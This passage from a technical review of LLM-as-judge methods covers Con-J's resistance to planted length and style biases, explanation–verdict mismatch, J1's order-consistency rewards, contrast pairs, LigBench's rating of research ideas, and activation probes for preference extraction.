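Ye and colleagues also tested whether Con-J picks up biases from its training data less readily than a scorer does. They used math pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, then planted a bias in a chosen share of the training pairs. To create a length bias, they had GPT-4o restate the preferred answer at the end. To create a style bias, they had it rewrite the preferred answer in plain language and the other in formal language. One test set had the opposite bias, so a grader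 relying on length or style would choose the wrong answer.

Con-J did better than the scorer after training on biased pairs. A version that gave only a verdict, without an explanation, fell clearly behind the full version on the reversed test once more than a fifth of the training pairs had the style bias, or more than a third had the length bias. When every training pair had the length bias, the full version was right on 58.7% of ordinary test pairs with a shorter correct answer, and the verdict-only version on 47.1%. Explanations reduced the damage, but 58.7% is still poor for a choice between two answers.

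The researchers suggest that a judge trained to write explanations must learn more than which answer won, so shortcuts such as length influence it less. They also suggest that Con-J keeps more of what the model had already learned, because it writes its verdict as ordinary text, while a scorer needs a new output layer that starts from random numbers. One result supports this. When a third of the pairs carried the style bias, the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the reversed pairs where Con-J beat the scorer, but only 49.8% of those where the scorer beat Con-J.

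If Con-J is less affected by biased labels because it keeps the model's earlier preferences, it may also learn less from good labels that contradict those preferences, such as labels that reflect the tastes of a particular group of readers. Math is also a favorable test, because the model can check which answer is correct, and nobody can check a travel post that way.

### Explanations that don't support the verdict

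One of the main attractions of this approach is that people can read the judge's reasons, but the reasons are less reliable than the verdicts. In one example, soldiers have five days to build 2,000 meters of line. They average 350 meters a day for the first three days, so they need to average 475 for the last two. Con-J correctly chose 475 over 700, but described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" in its explanation.

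Six graduate students rated the explanations of math judgments before and after training. The average rating for correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 on a five-point scale, while the average for whether the explanation fitted the verdict fell from 2.91 to 2.87 on a three-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings showed the same pattern as training went on. Ye and colleagues suspect this happens because the labels reward only the verdict. The revealed verdicts may also contribute, since the model learns from them to write reasons for a conclusion it was given.

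A weak explanation is a useful sign that the verdict may be wrong. Con-J's accuracy was 59.9% when GPT-4o found that the explanation didn't clearly support the verdict, compared with 85.0% overall.

The researchers shuffled the answers at random when they built the prompts, which encourages the judge to ignore order but does not guarantee it. They report that reversing the order had no significant effect on accuracy, and that Con-J chose the first and second answers about equally often. Both results are averages over many pairs, and a judge that picked at random would pass both checks, so they don't show how often reversing the order changes an individual verdict.

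### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

A more direct approach is to make consistency part of the training. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained comparison judges by reinforcement learning, starting from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, each with its reasoning, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

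The 22,000 training pairs needed no human labels. For 5,000 math problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary chatbot requests, a language model altered the request slightly and wrote a decent answer to the altered version, which served as the worse answer to the original request.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared three ways of handling answer order. The first showed each pair in one random order. The second showed it in both orders and rewarded each correct verdict separately. The third also showed both orders but rewarded the judge only if it was right both times. A judge that always picks the answer shown first gets half the possible reward under the second scheme and none under the third.

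They also trained a judge that reads one answer at a time, reasons about it and gives it a score from 0 to 10. This judge was trained on the same pairs and rewarded whenever it gave the better answer the higher score. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs in which one answer is verifiably right. "Undecided" means a flip for the comparison judges and a tie for the judges that read one answer.

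| Judge | Accuracy, first order | Accuracy, reverse order | Right in both orders | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained comparison | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| 8B, one random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| 8B, both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| 8B, reward only if right twice | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| 70B, both orders | 72.9% | 72.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
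| 8B, reads one answer | – | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| 70B, reads one answer | – | – | 65.0% | 13.7% |

On PPE Correctness, showing the judge both orders without the stricter reward did not reduce the flip rate, although it cut flips from 32.9% to 27.7% on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs. The stricter reward reduced flips on PPE Correctness by 8 percentage points. This made the judge more consistent, but its accuracy in a single order barely changed. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got wrong in both orders rose by about 3.3.

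The reward shapes the judge only during training, so this method also encourages order-independence without guaranteeing it. On new pairs, the 8B judge still changed more than a quarter of its verdicts when the order changed, and on JudgeBench it was right 52.3% of the time in one order and 64.6% in the other. The judge that reads one answer is guaranteed to be order-independent, as a trained scorer is, because it never sees the two answers together.

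Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that reading one answer works better when accuracy means being right in both orders. That measure counts every flip and every tie as a failure, and the judge that reads one answer has far fewer undecided pairs. If a flip or a tie instead counts as half right, most of the difference disappears:

| Judge | PPE Correctness, comparison | PPE Correctness, one answer | JudgeBench, comparison | JudgeBench, one answer |
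|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 70B | 72.6% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The 8B comparison judge in this table was trained with the stricter reward, while the 70B one was trained on both orders without it. Reading one answer worked slightly better at 8B, and reading both worked slightly better at 70B. This fits the earlier finding that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer, though the differences between the 70B judges are too small to give either format a clear lead.

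The comparison judges had mixed results against ordinary trained scorers. On the full PPE benchmark, which also includes human preferences, the 70B comparison judge reached 69.6%, while the best scorer in the study, a 27B model with about ten times as many training pairs, reached 67.5%. The 8B judge reached 59.8%, just below a scorer of the same size at 60.9%. The models and data differed, so these figures are weak evidence about which format is better.

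### Polished answers to the wrong question

Using a good answer to a different request as the worse half of a pair predates J1. In 2024, Zhou, Huang and colleagues used this method in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* to teach a judge not to prefer an answer just because it is well written. For each instruction in a large dataset, they found a similar one that asked for something different, and used its answer as the bad example. For instance, a request for a Hawaii packing list might be paired with a well-written list of things to see there. Later researchers used the same idea to build contrast pairs for training scorers.

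The judge started from Vicuna 7B, an early open chatbot, and was tested on LLMBar, which has one set of ordinary pairs and four sets of misleading ones. Average accuracy over the five sets rose from 39.7% to 57.2%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 71.5% to 69.0%.

Accuracy rose most on the two sets whose bad answers, like those in the training data, respond to a different instruction. It went from about 25% to 66% on one and 73% on the other. On a set of flawed answers written by GPT-4, it fell from 48.9% to 39.4%. The judge had learned to catch the kind of mistake it was trained on, but across the misleading sets as a group it was right only 54% of the time. The training targets the judge's bias toward polished answers and does not ensure that it gives the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped.

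### Comparing research ideas

A trained comparison judge can also be the basis of a scoring system. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one for research ideas. They collected 11,164 machine learning papers with public reviews and used a language model to summarize each paper as a goal, a main advance, methods and an experimental plan. They used the reviewers' scores, adjusted for differences between conferences, to determine which of two papers was better in overall rating, contribution and soundness.

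The judge's training data came from 15,000 pairs of papers on similar topics. A 72B Qwen2.5 model was given the correct verdict for each pair and wrote out reasoning for it. Smaller Qwen2.5 models were then trained to imitate that reasoning. The table shows accuracy on 269 pairs of other papers.

| Judge | Rating | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 51.4% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
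| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 71.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 50.6% | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 75.5% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.9% | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 80.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 82.0% | 69.5% | 82.6% |

The 14B judge was close to guessing before training and scored between 70% and 76% after it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still did better on rating and soundness without any training for the task. With 269 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference between the two trained judges may be due to chance.

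Two things could distort the comparison. First, the prompt allowed a tie, but the adjusted review scores almost never tie, so a judge that often replied "equal" would have lost accuracy for that reason alone. Training may have partly taught judges to pick a winner. Second, the papers and their reviews were public, so GPT-5 and Gemini may have been trained on some of them.

Imitation worked here, although it had failed for Con-J. One likely reason is that the reasoning came from a much larger model instead of the student itself. Another may be the learning rate. Con-J's was 200 times lower than LigBench's, and if its imitation version used the same rate, training may have changed the model very little. The LigBench judges used low-rank adaptation, which normally needs a higher rate, but not 200 times higher.

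LigBench turns verdicts into a score by comparing a new idea with one published paper after another. The expected result against a paper is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_paper − s_idea) / 1.5))

and the idea's score moves by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 5% with each comparison. An idea that currently scores 2.5 has an expected result of 0.18 against a paper that scores 3.5. If it wins, its score rises to about 2.9.

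Wang and colleagues report no order-swap test, and nothing in the training or scoring guarantees that the order of the ideas won't affect the result. If the new idea always came first and the judge added 0.8 to the log-odds of the first idea, as in the earlier worked example, the new idea's score would settle about half a point too high on the five-point scale. That is about as large as the gap between the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers (2.55 and 2.04) in a trial on 50 papers from a later conference. Random order would prevent this shift.

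### Reading the preference from inside the model

All these methods change the judge. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations.

The model receives the same two posts twice, once in a prompt ending with "the more engaging post is Choice 1" and once in a prompt ending with "the more engaging post is Choice 2". Each time, the researchers record the model's list of numbers for the last token, φ₁ or φ₂. The prompts are identical up to that token, so subtracting one list from the other cancels most of what they share, such as the topic and wording of the posts. The result still includes the difference between the words "1" and "2" and, if the method works, indicates which verdict matches the model's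 own judgment.

To remove the effect of the words, the researchers first subtract the average list for each ending, μ₁ or μ₂. The probability that the first choice is better is then

P = σ(w · [(φ₁ − μ₁) − (φ₂ − μ₂)])

where w is a list of weights. A supervised probe learns w from labeled pairs by logistic regression. An unsupervised probe uses no labels. It takes the direction along which the differences vary most, on the assumption that this is the direction of preference. Such a direction has no natural sign, so someone still has to determine which end stands for "Choice 1".

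The tests covered models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8. On three sets of rated texts and three of common-sense questions, unsupervised probes agreed with the labels better than prompting did in every case except the smallest Qwen model. A probe on a small model usually beat prompting on a much larger one from the same family.

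Supervised probes did better still. With 5,000 labeled examples, they outperformed fine-tuned versions of all three Gemma 2 models, whether the fine-tuning changed all the weights or only a small added set. This comparison used little training data. Fine-tuning made only one pass over the 5,000 examples, while Con-J was trained on at least ten times as many pairs. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

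Supervised probes transferred less well to new tasks than unsupervised ones. The researchers trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. The supervised probes had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the unsupervised ones. The unsupervised probes' results hardly depended on the training dataset, so they seem to find nearly the same direction every time, while training with labels seems to make the supervised ones rely more on features of a single task. Both kinds lost less accuracy than prompting on most of LLMBar's misleading pairs.

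The probes may not measure what the model uses to decide. When the researchers erased the probe's direction from every layer and prompted the model normally, its F1 on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03. The direction correlates with the preference but isn't needed to produce it. The researchers raise the possibility that the probe detects how the model reacts to a verdict already in its input.

The prompting baseline averaged the model's probabilities over both orders, so the probes' lead over it doesn't come only from correcting for position. The probes received each pair in one order, and subtracting the averages removes part of any position bias. Suppose the weighted difference is 3 when the first post is better and 1 when the second is, because the model favors "Choice 1". If each slot holds the better post equally often, the average is 2, and subtracting it leaves 1 and −1. This removes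 only bias that is the same for every pair. Bias that varies with the length or topic of the posts remains, so probes don't guarantee order-independence either. Running the probe in both orders and subtracting the two results before applying σ would guarantee it, but would take four passes through the model instead of two. Like PINE, a probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers.
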